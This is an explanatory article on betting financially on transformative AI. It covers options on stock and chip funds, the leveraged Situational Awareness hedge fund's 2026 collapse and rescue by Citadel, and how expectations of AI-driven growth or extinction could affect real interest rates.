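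The holder could also profit before the option expires, and before any boom shows up in share prices, if the market began to see a boom as more likely. One commenter with experience of options gave the example of an SPX call with a strike of 10,000, expiring in December 2029, which cost about $170 per unit of the index at an implied volatility of 14.9%. If sellers became more nervous and implied volatility rose to 20%, the call would be worth $370, and at 25% it would be worth $600, even with the index unchanged.

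Another commenter suggested reducing the cost with a "ratio backspread", which means selling one call at a nearer strike and using the money to buy several at a further one. The trade can make a little if the market falls and a lot if it rises sharply. It loses money if the price ends up around the further strike, which is a drawback for anyone who expects AI to arrive a bit late.

### Index funds or single companies

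Calls on the S&P 500 could return more than calls on chip companies, though the latter seem a more natural bet on AI. When a commenter proposed buying calls on 20 or 30 technology companies, lc answered that options on single shares cost much more than options on the whole market because sellers see single shares as much more volatile. In January 2025, with Nvidia at $147, Sapphire found that a two-year call with a strike of $300 cost about $14. Even if Nvidia tripled, the buyer would make only about ten times their money. The S&P 500 call with a strike of 12,000 could return about 100 times its cost if the index reached 14,000 by the end of 2028.

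Those two multiples are a poor guide to which is the better buy, because Nvidia has tripled within two years more than once, while the S&P 500 has very rarely more than doubled within four. Another commenter questioned the price difference itself, saying that long-dated calls on Microsoft or the chipmaker TSMC had about the same implied volatility as calls on SMH, though Nvidia's was higher. This commenter thought the closer link to AI was worth paying for, unless AI sped up the whole economy.

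The deeper objection is that listed companies might not earn the profits from AI. One critic wrote that new technology often hurts established companies, and that AI might let customers of a large software firm such as Oracle switch to free alternatives. Cheap AI could also force companies to cut prices until their margins shrink. lc replied that VTI adds companies as they go public, but the critic answered that the leading AI labs were staying private for much longer. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed, so VTI can now gain from their future growth. But most of Anthropic's rise to $1.5 trillion came before its listing, when VTI could gain from it only through the stakes held by companies like Amazon and Google.

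Higher interest rates are a further threat to index calls. Chow and colleagues pointed out that higher rates can cancel out the effect of higher profits on share prices, and if share prices don't rise, every call in lc's list expires worthless. An investor in SMH needs chip profits to grow enough to outweigh higher rates, while an investor in VTI needs profits across the whole economy to do so, which is a demanding requirement.

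### Calls as insurance for wages

lc gave a second reason to buy: the calls might pay at the very time when AI made lc's own skills worthless. This could make them worth buying even at a fair price. People insure their houses knowing that they will lose money on average, because they receive the payment when they need it most.

A programmer who earns $100,000 a year could spend $10,000 on the two-year call in the worked example, priced at 6.3. If AI halves the programmer's pay and drives the market to 250, the calls pay about $159,000, enough to replace more than three years of lost pay. At 200, they pay about $79,000. If the market only reaches 140, they pay nothing, and the programmer loses the $10,000 as well as half their pay.

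The last case is the weak point of the argument. House insurance pays when the house burns down, but a call pays when share prices rise, which may not coincide with the buyer's loss. AI might take over one occupation years before it raises share prices, or cut wages after a two-year call has expired. The gains might also go to companies outside the index. In Chen's model, the typical household ends up poorer while dividends at listed companies outside AI rise by only 20%. A rise in the discount rate from 5% to 6% would cancel the effect on their share prices. Calls on listed AI companies, whose dividends grow far more, would be much better insurance, but they cost more.

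Replacing expiring options might also become expensive if demand grows. A commenter pointed out that lc's options would rise sharply in value if many workers with automatable jobs bought them as a hedge. Existing holders would profit, but anyone who needed a new contract would pay more.

### What the options returned

lc had started buying in January 2024, and the basket had doubled in value by the time of the post, partly, lc admitted, through luck with the timing of announcements from the US central bank. A commenter looking back about 18 months after the post called the thesis "basically right". It has held up less well since.

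lc never published purchase prices or exact expiry dates, so the table estimates what a reader would have paid on the day of the post. It uses the Black–Scholes formula with volatilities of 14–18% for the three broad funds and 32% for SMH, and assumes that the two-year calls expired in January 2026. The three-year calls have a few weeks left at most, and the table shows what they would pay at the closing prices of 4 December 2026. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and the Nasdaq-100 at about 26,890, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). Those levels put SPY near $728 and QQQ near $653. All the fund prices are approximate.

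| Call | Fund in March 2024 | Estimated premium | Fund at the end | Call pays | Multiple on call | Multiple on fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMH, $290 | $225 | $24 | $400 | $110 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| VTI, $340 | $260 | $4 | $340 | close to 0 | close to 0 | 1.3 |
| QQQ, $640 | $444 | $15 | $653 | $13 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| SPY, $750 | $523 | $7 | $728 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

A reader who put $100 into each call would have had roughly $550 at the end, and one who bought the funds instead would have had about $595. lc paid less for the calls and may have done about twice as well as the reader. Nearly all the money came from the chip fund. lc thought the calls on the broad market were the most underpriced, but they did worst, even though US shares had risen strongly and AI had advanced very fast.

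The results for the other quoted prices are similar. The QQQ call with a strike of $485, which cost $77.40, would have paid about $168 on 4 December, 2.2 times its cost. The QQQ call with a strike of $720 would have paid nothing, although the fund had gained 36%. Sapphire's Nvidia call will almost certainly expire worthless in January, because options traders expected the share to end the first week of December between about $136 and $158, according to 中财网's *期权交易员预测英伟达本周股价波动8%* (2026), a Chinese market report. The SPX call with a strike of 10,000 has three years left. At an implied volatility of 15%, the formula values it at about $250, up from $170, while the index has risen by about a fifth.

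The call's value depended heavily on the date of sale. At the end of March 2026 the S&P 500 fell below 6,290 (Barchart, *The S&P 500 Dropped Below 6,300 and Is Already Bouncing*, 2026), and the SPY call looked hopeless. By early July the index had reached 7,543.64 (Saxo, *Options Brief*, 2026), just above the equivalent of the $750 strike. The formula puts the call at about $40 at that point, more than five times the estimated premium. The index was at almost the same level at the end of October, judging by the monthly fall reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), but the call was worth only about $22 because it had less than two months left. On 20 November the index was 10% below its October record (Associated Press, *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops*, 2026), and by 4 December the call was worth a few dollars, all of which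 reflected the chance of a late recovery.

Chip shares swung even more. A holder who renewed the SMH call in January 2026 at 40% above the market would have had a strike of about $560. The fund stood at $581.45 on 7 July, as the summer sell-off was starting, according to the Taiwanese market report *AI定海神針甦醒* (鉅亨網, 2026). Concern about AI shares returned in late October, when Cboe's *Tech Risk Premium Rising Ahead of Key Earnings* (2026) noted a higher volatility premium on technology shares. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that SMH rose 15% on 23 November and fell 7% the next day to $426.75, which left it far below the strike of a call that could have paid out in July.

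Swings like these have made new options on chip companies expensive. Xu (2026) reports in *Hedging Demand Spikes Amid AI-Driven Market Rotation* that SMH's one-month implied volatility reached 59% in mid-July, a one-year high and a record 44 points above the S&P 500's. It was still 47.8% on 13 November, higher than on almost four fifths of days in the preceding year, according to Options Analysis Suite's *VanEck Semiconductor ETF (SMH) Volatility Skew* (2026). Two-year implied volatility usually moves less, but if it has risen from about 30% to 45%, a buyer of the call in the worked example now needs a 28% chance that chip shares will double within two years, up from 13%.

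## Borrowed money: the case of the Situational Awareness fund

An investor who finds call options too expensive can borrow money and buy shares with it. The interest is usually far less than the premium on a far out-of-the-money call. A steady rise of 15% a year is also enough for a profit, though it would leave a series of such calls worthless. But unlike the seller of an option, a lender can demand more collateral after a few bad weeks.

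Situational Awareness is the best-known attempt to bet on early transformative AI with borrowed money. Leopold Aschenbrenner founded it in 2024 as a hedge fund, a private fund, open to institutions and wealthy people, that may borrow and take short positions. It grew its investors' money more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, then lost two thirds of the total in July.

### An essay and a fund

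Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the control of future AI systems until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. It predicted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about the end of the decade, and an enormous build-out of chips, data centres and power plants along the way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that Aschenbrenner made a case that the world hadn't come close to "pricing in" what was about to happen (Fortune, 2025).

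The fund opened that July, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner invested almost all of his own wealth in it, according to *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026). According to TBPN Digest (2025), outside investors agreed to lock up their money for years, which is rare for a hedge fund, and the fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025.

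*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025. Combined with the first-half gain of 47%, these imply a loss of about 12% in the first quarter and a gain of about 205% for the whole year. By the end of June 2026 the fund was up another 439%.

Goldman concluded from the fund's filings that Aschenbrenner expected electricity and computing capacity to be the scarce inputs, and that he favored suppliers of both over companies that build AI models. According to HedgeTrace's *Situational Awareness LP*, the largest reported positions at the end of 2025 were $1.2 billion in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, $911 million in the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and $747 million in Intel. The fund also held two memory-chip makers, Sandisk and South Korea's SK Hynix, and Bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific and IREN, because their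 sites have large power supplies and can host AI chips instead. It shorted software companies, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to hurt. It also came to own a private stake in Anthropic worth several billion dollars.

### What the quarterly filings leave out

Many people tried to copy the fund by reading its regulatory filings. A US investment manager with at least $100 million in listed US shares must list them on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form includes any put and call options the manager has bought on those shares. It excludes short positions, options the manager has sold, shares that trade only abroad, private stakes and debts, so nobody could calculate the fund's leverage from its filings.

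Goldman counts all derivatives among the hidden items, but options the fund has bought do appear in its reported holdings. HedgeTrace lists the three largest positions in December 2025 as calls, and they make up just over half of Goldman's $5.5 billion figure for the fund's US share exposure. Managers report calls at the full value of the shares they cover, which can be many times what the calls cost.

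The fund's filing for March 2026 drew a lot of attention because it showed new put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and so gain value when the price falls. Barchart (2026) found new puts on more than $1.5 billion of Nvidia shares and more than $2 billion of SMH, the chip fund, along with puts on Broadcom, Oracle, TSMC and several others.

Under the Black–Scholes formula, a three-month put with a strike 10% below the market costs about 3.3% of the share price if implied volatility is 40%. Puts on $2 billion of chip shares would cost about $66 million, which is the most the buyer could lose. If the shares fell by 30%, the puts would pay $400 million. The fund's actual cost is unknown because the form lists neither strikes nor expiry dates.

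Aschenbrenner may have bought the puts as insurance for the fund's other holdings, or as a bet that Nvidia would do worse than the makers of memory and power equipment. The March filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them in July, when they would have been very useful. Readers can also mistake a put for a bet on rising prices. The Free Press names the VanEck Semiconductor fund (SMH) among the AI-related stocks that Aschenbrenner "loaded up on", although the $2 billion position in March was in puts, which would have gained from a fall.

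### How a lender ends a bet

Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, which is a leverage of 4. If the shares rise by 10%, the investor gains $40, or 40%, before interest. If they fall by 25%, the investor owes the lender all of the remaining $300.

The lender won't wait that long. Lenders require the investor's own money, called equity, to stay above some fraction of the assets. If L is the leverage and m is the required fraction, a margin call comes after a fall of

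fall = 1 − (1 − 1/L) ÷ (1 − m)

With L = 4 and m = 15%, the fall is 11.8%. The shares are then worth $353 and the debt is still $300, so the equity is $53, or 15% of the assets.

| Leverage | Fall that triggers a margin call (m = 15%) | Fall that wipes out the investor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 12% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 20% |

An investor who gets a margin call and has no spare cash must sell. Suppose the shares fall by 15% before the investor acts, leaving $340 of shares and $40 of equity. Selling $73 of shares at full price and using the proceeds to repay part of the loan brings equity back to 15% of the value of the remaining shares. If buyers insist on a 10% discount, the investor has to sell $220 of shares, and equity drops to $18. At a discount of 15% or more, selling can't restore the ratio. Large holders who must sell within hours face discounts like these,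 and their sales lower the price of the shares they keep.

Lenders can also raise the margin requirement, m, and they tend to do it when prices are volatile. At a leverage of 4, equity is 25% of assets, so raising the requirement from 15% to 30% triggers a margin call even if prices haven't changed.

Leverage falls when a bet goes well, unless the investor keeps borrowing. If someone borrowed $300 once and their own $100 then grew by 439%, they would have $839 of shares and $539 of equity, a leverage of less than 1.6. They would lose 54% of their equity if the shares then fell 35%, but the lender would have no reason to make a margin call. So a fund that still has a leverage of 3 or 4 after gains like those must have kept borrowing against them as its shares rose.

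### July 2026

Situational Awareness apparently invested with borrowed money, though accounts of its leverage differ. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites the Wall Street Journal for leverage of three to four times, but explains this as $3 to $4 of debt per dollar of capital, which would be leverage of four to five times. Son gives a maximum of 400%. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reported that the four largest holdings in the fund's March filing had each dropped by more than 35% during July. At a steady leverage of four times, a 35% fall in everything the fund owned would have cost 140% of the investors' money, so leverage across the whole fund was probably lower, or fell quickly as the fund sold shares.

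The sell-off began in the first half of the month. Traders worried that technology companies were spending heavily on AI without clear returns, and that borrowing was becoming more expensive. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002. At their lowest, SK Hynix and CoreWeave traded at half their peak prices. Short positions normally reduce a fund's losses when the market falls, but Aschenbrenner had shorted software shares such as Adobe, which rose, so he was losing money on both his long and short positions.

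On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that lower prices had created the best opportunity to buy AI shares since early 2025, according to a Financial Times report that The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner's $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses* summarises. The fund also approached existing investors and lenders for more capital. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and were shorting those shares, expecting it would have to sell.

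The fund's prime brokers, the bank departments that lend to hedge funds, included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. As they demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down and led to further demands. In a letter to investors, seen by Sen and Saini (2026), he compared this to a bank run. The comparison fits because the long lock-up kept the fund's investors from withdrawing their money, but the banks could still demand more collateral. A trader can be right about a price and still run out of money before it corrects, which economists call a limit to arbitrage.

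On Wednesday 29 July, executives at Citadel, the hedge fund firm run by Ken Griffin, contacted Aschenbrenner. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen report that Griffin and senior colleagues stayed up all night studying the fund's positions. Before trading opened on Thursday, Citadel bought most of Situational Awareness's $16 billion of public shares. It had bought similar distressed portfolios from the hedge funds Amaranth and Sowood about two decades earlier.

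The discount was 10% according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026), and "more than 10%" according to Roytburg. Sources also disagree about how much Citadel bought. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* refers to the entire public portfolio. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, reported on the day of the sale that Citadel bought only the part financed with borrowed money and that the fund kept the rest. Their account is more specific and is consistent with reports that Citadel bought "most" or "the bulk" of the portfolio. Aschenbrenner used the cash to pay off the lenders and told investors that the fund no longer had leverage.

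Prices then recovered, with CoreWeave rising 47%, Sandisk 33% and SK Hynix 19% over about five trading days. On a $16 billion portfolio, a 10% discount costs $1.6 billion, and missing a 30% rebound costs another $4.8 billion. Citadel's main fund had been roughly flat for July before the purchase and ended the month up 5.9%. But Griffin wasn't making a long bet on AI. Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction."*, found that Citadel had shed more than 80% of the risk within three weeks, while the shares were still climbing.

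### The Anthropic stake

While Citadel was studying the shares, Aschenbrenner was also trying to sell part of the fund's stake in Anthropic. Because Anthropic had to approve any transfer, he could approach only firms that already owned its stock, including the venture firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, Michael Dell's family office and the investment firm XN. He offered a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours (Dina 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*). When David Mann, who runs another family office with Anthropic shares, received a call, he guessed at once that the fund was in trouble. Besides accepting a discount, a forced seller of private shares reveals its desperation to every possible buyer.

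Despite that headline, the sale of Anthropic shares probably never went through. Roytburg writes that the deal to sell $3.5 billion of them fell apart and that the fund kept its whole stake. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness explored private asset sales before striking Citadel portfolio deal*, citing Bloomberg, also reports that the talks with Sequoia and Greenoaks ended without a sale. In November the fund still held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic shares.

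If the discount was from the price in Anthropic's May round, $3.5 billion of shares would have sold for $2.8 billion in July. The same shares were worth about $5 billion at the offering price in November, about $2.2 billion more than selling them in July would have raised.

### How much did investors lose?

Aschenbrenner reported that the fund lost 67% in July and was still up 80% for the year. These figures are consistent, since a gain of 439% turns $100 into $539, and losing 67% of that leaves $178.

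The dollar amounts are harder to reconcile. Son says the fund fell from a peak of $45 billion in early July to about $10 billion, whereas Faber called it a $24 billion fund. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, puts the July loss at an estimated $30 billion, and Varun puts it at about $35 billion. But if the fund had $10 billion left after losing 67%, it started July with about $30 billion and lost about $20 billion over the month. The larger figures could still be right if the fund gained 50% in the first days of July before falling to $10 billion. Alternatively, the $45 billion may have included borrowed money.

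An investor's result depended heavily on when they joined. Based on the reported returns, $100 invested at the start of 2025 had become about $575 by the end of September 2026. The same amount had become $188.50 if invested at the start of 2026, and $35 if invested at the end of June. Funds attract most of their money after their best results, so a good average return over the life of a fund can hide large losses on most of the money invested in it.

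Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, may be an example. It said that the crash left its stake flat for the year, although the fund was up 80%, presumably because some of Jane Street's money had gone in after January. The firm lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Only part of that loss came from the fund, as Jane Street had also bet the wrong way in Asian share markets and owned AI investments directly. It still had more than $40 billion of net trading revenue for the year so far.

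### Subpoenas, another sell-off and a relaunch

In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission sent large banks subpoenas about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White caution in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) that such an inquiry doesn't make the fund a target and may end without any action. The fund said it would cooperate.

The fund lost 65% after fees over the whole third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). It must therefore have gained about 5% over August and September, when, by Aschenbrenner's account, it was using no borrowed money. Varun, writing at the end of November, treats the 88.5% as the gain for the year to date, but that figure leaves out October, when AI shares fell sharply again.

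This second sell-off reflected doubts about share prices and about how companies would pay for the planned data centres. Among companies that rent out AI computing power, IREN fell by 41% in October, Nebius by 35% and SharonAI, which is Australian, by 58%. At the end of September, Situational Awareness owned more than $440 million of SharonAI shares, as well as call options on Nebius, Sandisk and others. If it kept the SharonAI shares through October, it lost about $255 million on them. A fund with $10 billion and no debt would have lost about 2.5% of its assets, and nobody could have forced it to sell.

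Aschenbrenner remained confident in early AI. In a November letter he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028", backed Anthropic and expected Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. He was also considering reducing the fund's Anthropic holding, though he still liked the shares at their offering price. After Anthropic listed, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies. Much of the shift from private to public holdings probably came from that listing.

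Aschenbrenner told the New Yorker that "the market humbled us", but he wants to borrow again. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports talks with banks and investors about a "Situational Awareness 2.0" that might raise new money in 2027. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after the crisis. Jefferies, one of the banks in the new talks, had earlier turned the fund down because it was concerned about the fund's hedging. The fund now has about 30 employees, up from the eight it disclosed in June, and is looking for a chief risk officer. None of the plans was final in November.

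### A good idea with too much debt?

Many observers blamed the borrowing. Kim (2026), in *The Big Lesson from the Implosion*, counts the fund among hedge funds that began with a good idea and collapsed through hubris and too much leverage, as Long-Term Capital Management did in 1998. Semafor compares it with Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 cost its banks billions. The Situational Awareness fund's lenders did better than those banks because Citadel's money arrived before the fund's equity ran out.

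Other investors' results support this explanation. Point72's AI fund Turion lost 11.4% in July and Whale Rock's main fund, which was also heavily invested in AI, lost 21.7%, according to Hedgeweek. Neither had to sell its portfolio overnight. Several of Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions had also come true by then. Spending on AI infrastructure had grown to rival the US defence budget, and AI was outperforming people with doctorates at intellectual tasks.

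The quick rebound after the Citadel deal is weaker evidence than it seems. If forced sales and short sellers had pushed prices below what other investors thought the shares were worth, prices would recover once the forced sales stopped, whether or not AI was about to transform the economy.

October is a better test of the idea, because the same sort of companies fell by a third or more even though the fund was no longer unloading a leveraged portfolio. Investors doubted that those companies would earn enough to justify their spending. That counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner's view of who will profit from AI, since the owners of data centres could build too many and have to compete on price even if AI advances as fast as he expects. The rise in software shares in July is weak evidence against the other half of the trade. The two sell-offs provide little evidence about when transformative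 AI will arrive, and neither does the 439% gain, which came from borrowed money in a rising market.

Even someone who fully accepts the thesis has to decide how much to borrow. The Free Press accuses Aschenbrenner of going "full Kelly", and explains this as chasing the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The Kelly criterion is in fact more cautious than that. It gives the leverage that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run:

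best leverage = (expected return − interest rate) ÷ volatility²

Suppose an investor expects AI shares to return 50% a year more than the interest rate, which is very optimistic by normal standards, and volatility is also 50%. The best leverage for long-run growth is the excess return divided by the square of volatility, or 0.5 ÷ 0.5² = 2. At a leverage of 4, large losses reduce long-run growth so much that the investor would do no better than leaving the money in the bank. SMH's implied volatility was 59% in mid-July. At that volatility, an investor would have to expect chip shares to beat the interest rate by about 139% a year for a leverage of 4 to make sense.

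## Why early AI might raise interest rates

Shares, call options and leveraged funds pay off only if particular companies profit from AI, so the investor has to guess which ones. A bet on interest rates might avoid this. If AI makes people far richer or kills them, money they save today will do them little good, whichever company built the AI. Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect either outcome would save less, which would raise real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

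Someone who expects to earn ten times as much next year has little reason to save and may want to borrow. If everybody expects to be richer, everybody wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compares savings to apples, which cost more when fewer are for sale. People who expect human extinction next year have no reason to save either, because neither they nor their heirs would be alive to spend the money.

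### A formula for the real rate

Suppose someone can lend a dollar for a year at a real rate of r. Most people would rather have things sooner, so even with no growth and no danger they want some interest, perhaps 1%. If there is a 5% chance that humanity will be extinct within the year, they want about 5% more, to make up for the chance that they never get to spend the money. They also want more if they expect to be richer next year, because an extra dollar will then matter less to them. Adding these up gives the real rate at which they are just willing to lend:

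r = ρ + x + θ × g

Here ρ is impatience, x is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption and θ is people's aversion to uneven consumption. When a person's consumption grows by 1%, an extra dollar becomes about θ% less valuable to them. If θ is 1, a person whose consumption doubles gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

Without x, this is the Ramsey rule, a standard result in macroeconomics. Chow and colleagues count extinction risk as part of ρ, and Growiec and Prettner (2025) also treat this risk as a source of impatience in *The Paradox of Doom*. The table uses a ρ of 1%.

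| Expected future | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 16% | 31% | 61% |
| 2% growth, 5% yearly extinction risk | 7% | 8% | 10% |

Chow and colleagues set θ at 1, so if growth rises from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate rises from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

Economists usually put θ between 0.5 and 5, but one study of mortgage borrowers implies a value of 10. With θ at 10, the formula gives an absurd real rate of 21% for ordinary growth of 2%, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. The effect of extinction risk doesn't depend on θ, so a 5% yearly risk adds 5 percentage points in every column.

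### What a mere probability does

Even a modest probability of transformative AI is enough to affect long-term bonds. A bond might make a single payment of $100, adjusted for inflation, after 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that this payment could be worthless to the bond's owner, who might be dead by then or living in a world so abundant that everyone can already have whatever they want.

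Let p be the probability that one of these happens before the bond matures. A buyer who would otherwise pay $40 for the bond would now pay only $40 × (1 − p). The lower price means a higher yield. Spread over 30 years, the increase is:

rise in yield = −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Probability of transformative AI within 30 years | Price of the bond | Rise in yield (percentage points) |
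|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | 0 |
| 10% | $36 | 0.4 |
| 20% | $32 | 0.7 |
| 50% | $20 | 2.3 |
| 80% | $8 | 5.4 |

This simplified calculation assumes that the government always pays, the owner holds the bond until it matures, everyone who trades it agrees on p, and worlds without transformative AI look just as they would have looked anyway.

It also assumes that the payment is worth nothing in every world with transformative AI, which is roughly right if AI arrives early. After 20 years of 30% growth, people would be more than 100 times richer than they would have been at 1.8% growth. If θ is 1, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% of its normal value to them. But if AI arrives in year 25 and goes well, the remaining five years make people only about 3.4 times richer, and an extra dollar is still worth 29% of its normal value.

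The prospect of early AI raises yields more on shorter bonds than on longer ones. An investor who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and no chance after that, should want an extra 2.3 percentage points of annual yield on a 30-year bond but 6.9 on a ten-year bond, because the same loss is spread over a third as many years.

Chow and colleagues built a fuller model that doesn't treat the payment as worthless. Transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it does arrive, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of such AI and 5.9% with the smoothed Cotra timelines, an increase of 3.1 points. Those timelines imply about a 63% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, for which the simplified formula gives a similar 3.3 points. Slower timelines, with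 a 20% chance by 2043, add only 1.1 points.

In this model, the 30-year rate depends little on whether AI goes well or badly. Raising the chance of AI killing everyone from 0% to 100% lifts the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

In the post's model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would raise 30-year real rates by 13 percentage points. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly chance stays the same after those five years, which makes transformative AI about 98% likely within 30 years. For someone who also sees a 50% chance within five years but otherwise expects a very long wait, the simplified formula gives a rise of only 2.3 percentage points.

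Interest rates have been far below the levels that short AI timelines imply. Chow and colleagues infer from this that markets either don't expect transformative AI soon or are badly wrong.

### Do real rates follow growth?

The theory is only useful to an investor if real rates respond to expected growth in practice. Much of the earlier research found little relationship between the two, or even a negative one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, attribute these results to most researchers estimating expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7% and falling quickly. A simple extrapolation would have forecast 3.7% for the year ahead, whereas professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error in expected inflation produces an equally large error in the estimated real rate.

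The paper avoids this by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields show the real rate fairly directly. These bonds are quite new, and the sample covers 14 countries, with data starting in 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. For a larger sample, the paper takes the yields on ordinary ten-year government bonds and subtracts forecasters' expectations of inflation over the next ten years, from surveys covering 89 countries. It also subtracts an estimate of default risk, based on what investors pay to insure against default.

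They then compared changes in these real rates with changes in forecasters' expectations of growth over the next ten years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from about 0.2 to 1. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next decade or more, though the periods overlap so much that there are few independent observations.

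Expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The evidence also comes from small changes in expected growth. To limit the effect of outliers, the analysis excluded cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between one survey and the next. Applying the average estimate to a jump from 2% to 30% growth would give a rise of about 15 percentage points in the real rate, but no modern economy has made such a jump.

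These regressions also do not show that growth expectations cause the change in rates. A planned test of this uses announcements of new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The November 2023 version includes the result that the test is meant to show, but the section is marked "In progress" and has no figures. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version's cross-country finding as a positive correlation.

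Short-term rates can also be misleading. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive and growth slows, so high real rates go with low growth for a year or two. The theory concerns the long run, after prices and wages have adjusted. Halperin noted in March 2026 that the 30-year US real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy. He thinks an expectation of 30% growth would be unmistakable in interest rates, while an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. If each percentage point of growth adds 0.53 points to interest rates, a rise in expected growth from 2.5% to 5% would add only about 1.3 points.

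There is no comparable data on interest rates for extinction risk, so Chow and colleagues use evidence from people who learn that they may live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show how interest rates change when everyone faces the same risk.

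Surveys from the Cold War come closer to that situation, but the authors have described them inconsistently. According to their forum post, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but according to their paper, they saved more in several of the studies. The post is probably right about at least one of these, since Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod titled their study *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction, because many people would survive it and need their savings.

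### What could keep rates down

People who are unsure how AI will affect them might save more as a precaution. Suppose someone has an even chance of their income doubling or halving next year. On average they will be 25% richer. But if θ is 1, an extra dollar next year will be worth half as much to them as one today in the good case and twice as much in the bad case, or 1.25 times as much on average. They should therefore save more, despite expecting to be richer. If log growth follows a bell curve, this effect lowers the real rate by ½ × θ² × the variance of log growth.

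Chow and colleagues tested a version of this objection by adding a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053. With the Cotra timelines, 30-year rates still rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 3.1 without that chance. This seems to answer worries about stagnation well, but it is less convincing for a programmer who fears losing half their pay, because zero growth leaves people no poorer than they are now.

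If people expect AI's gains to go only to the owners of AI companies, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors influence prices more than poor ones do, so their wish to spend early would matter most. They add that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefiting nearly everyone.

A newer model by the economist Caleb Maresca challenges both replies. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds may be workers who own few shares and want to save because they expect their wages to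 fall, even as the economy grows. If bond prices depend on these workers, the billionaires' wish to spend early won't push up yields.

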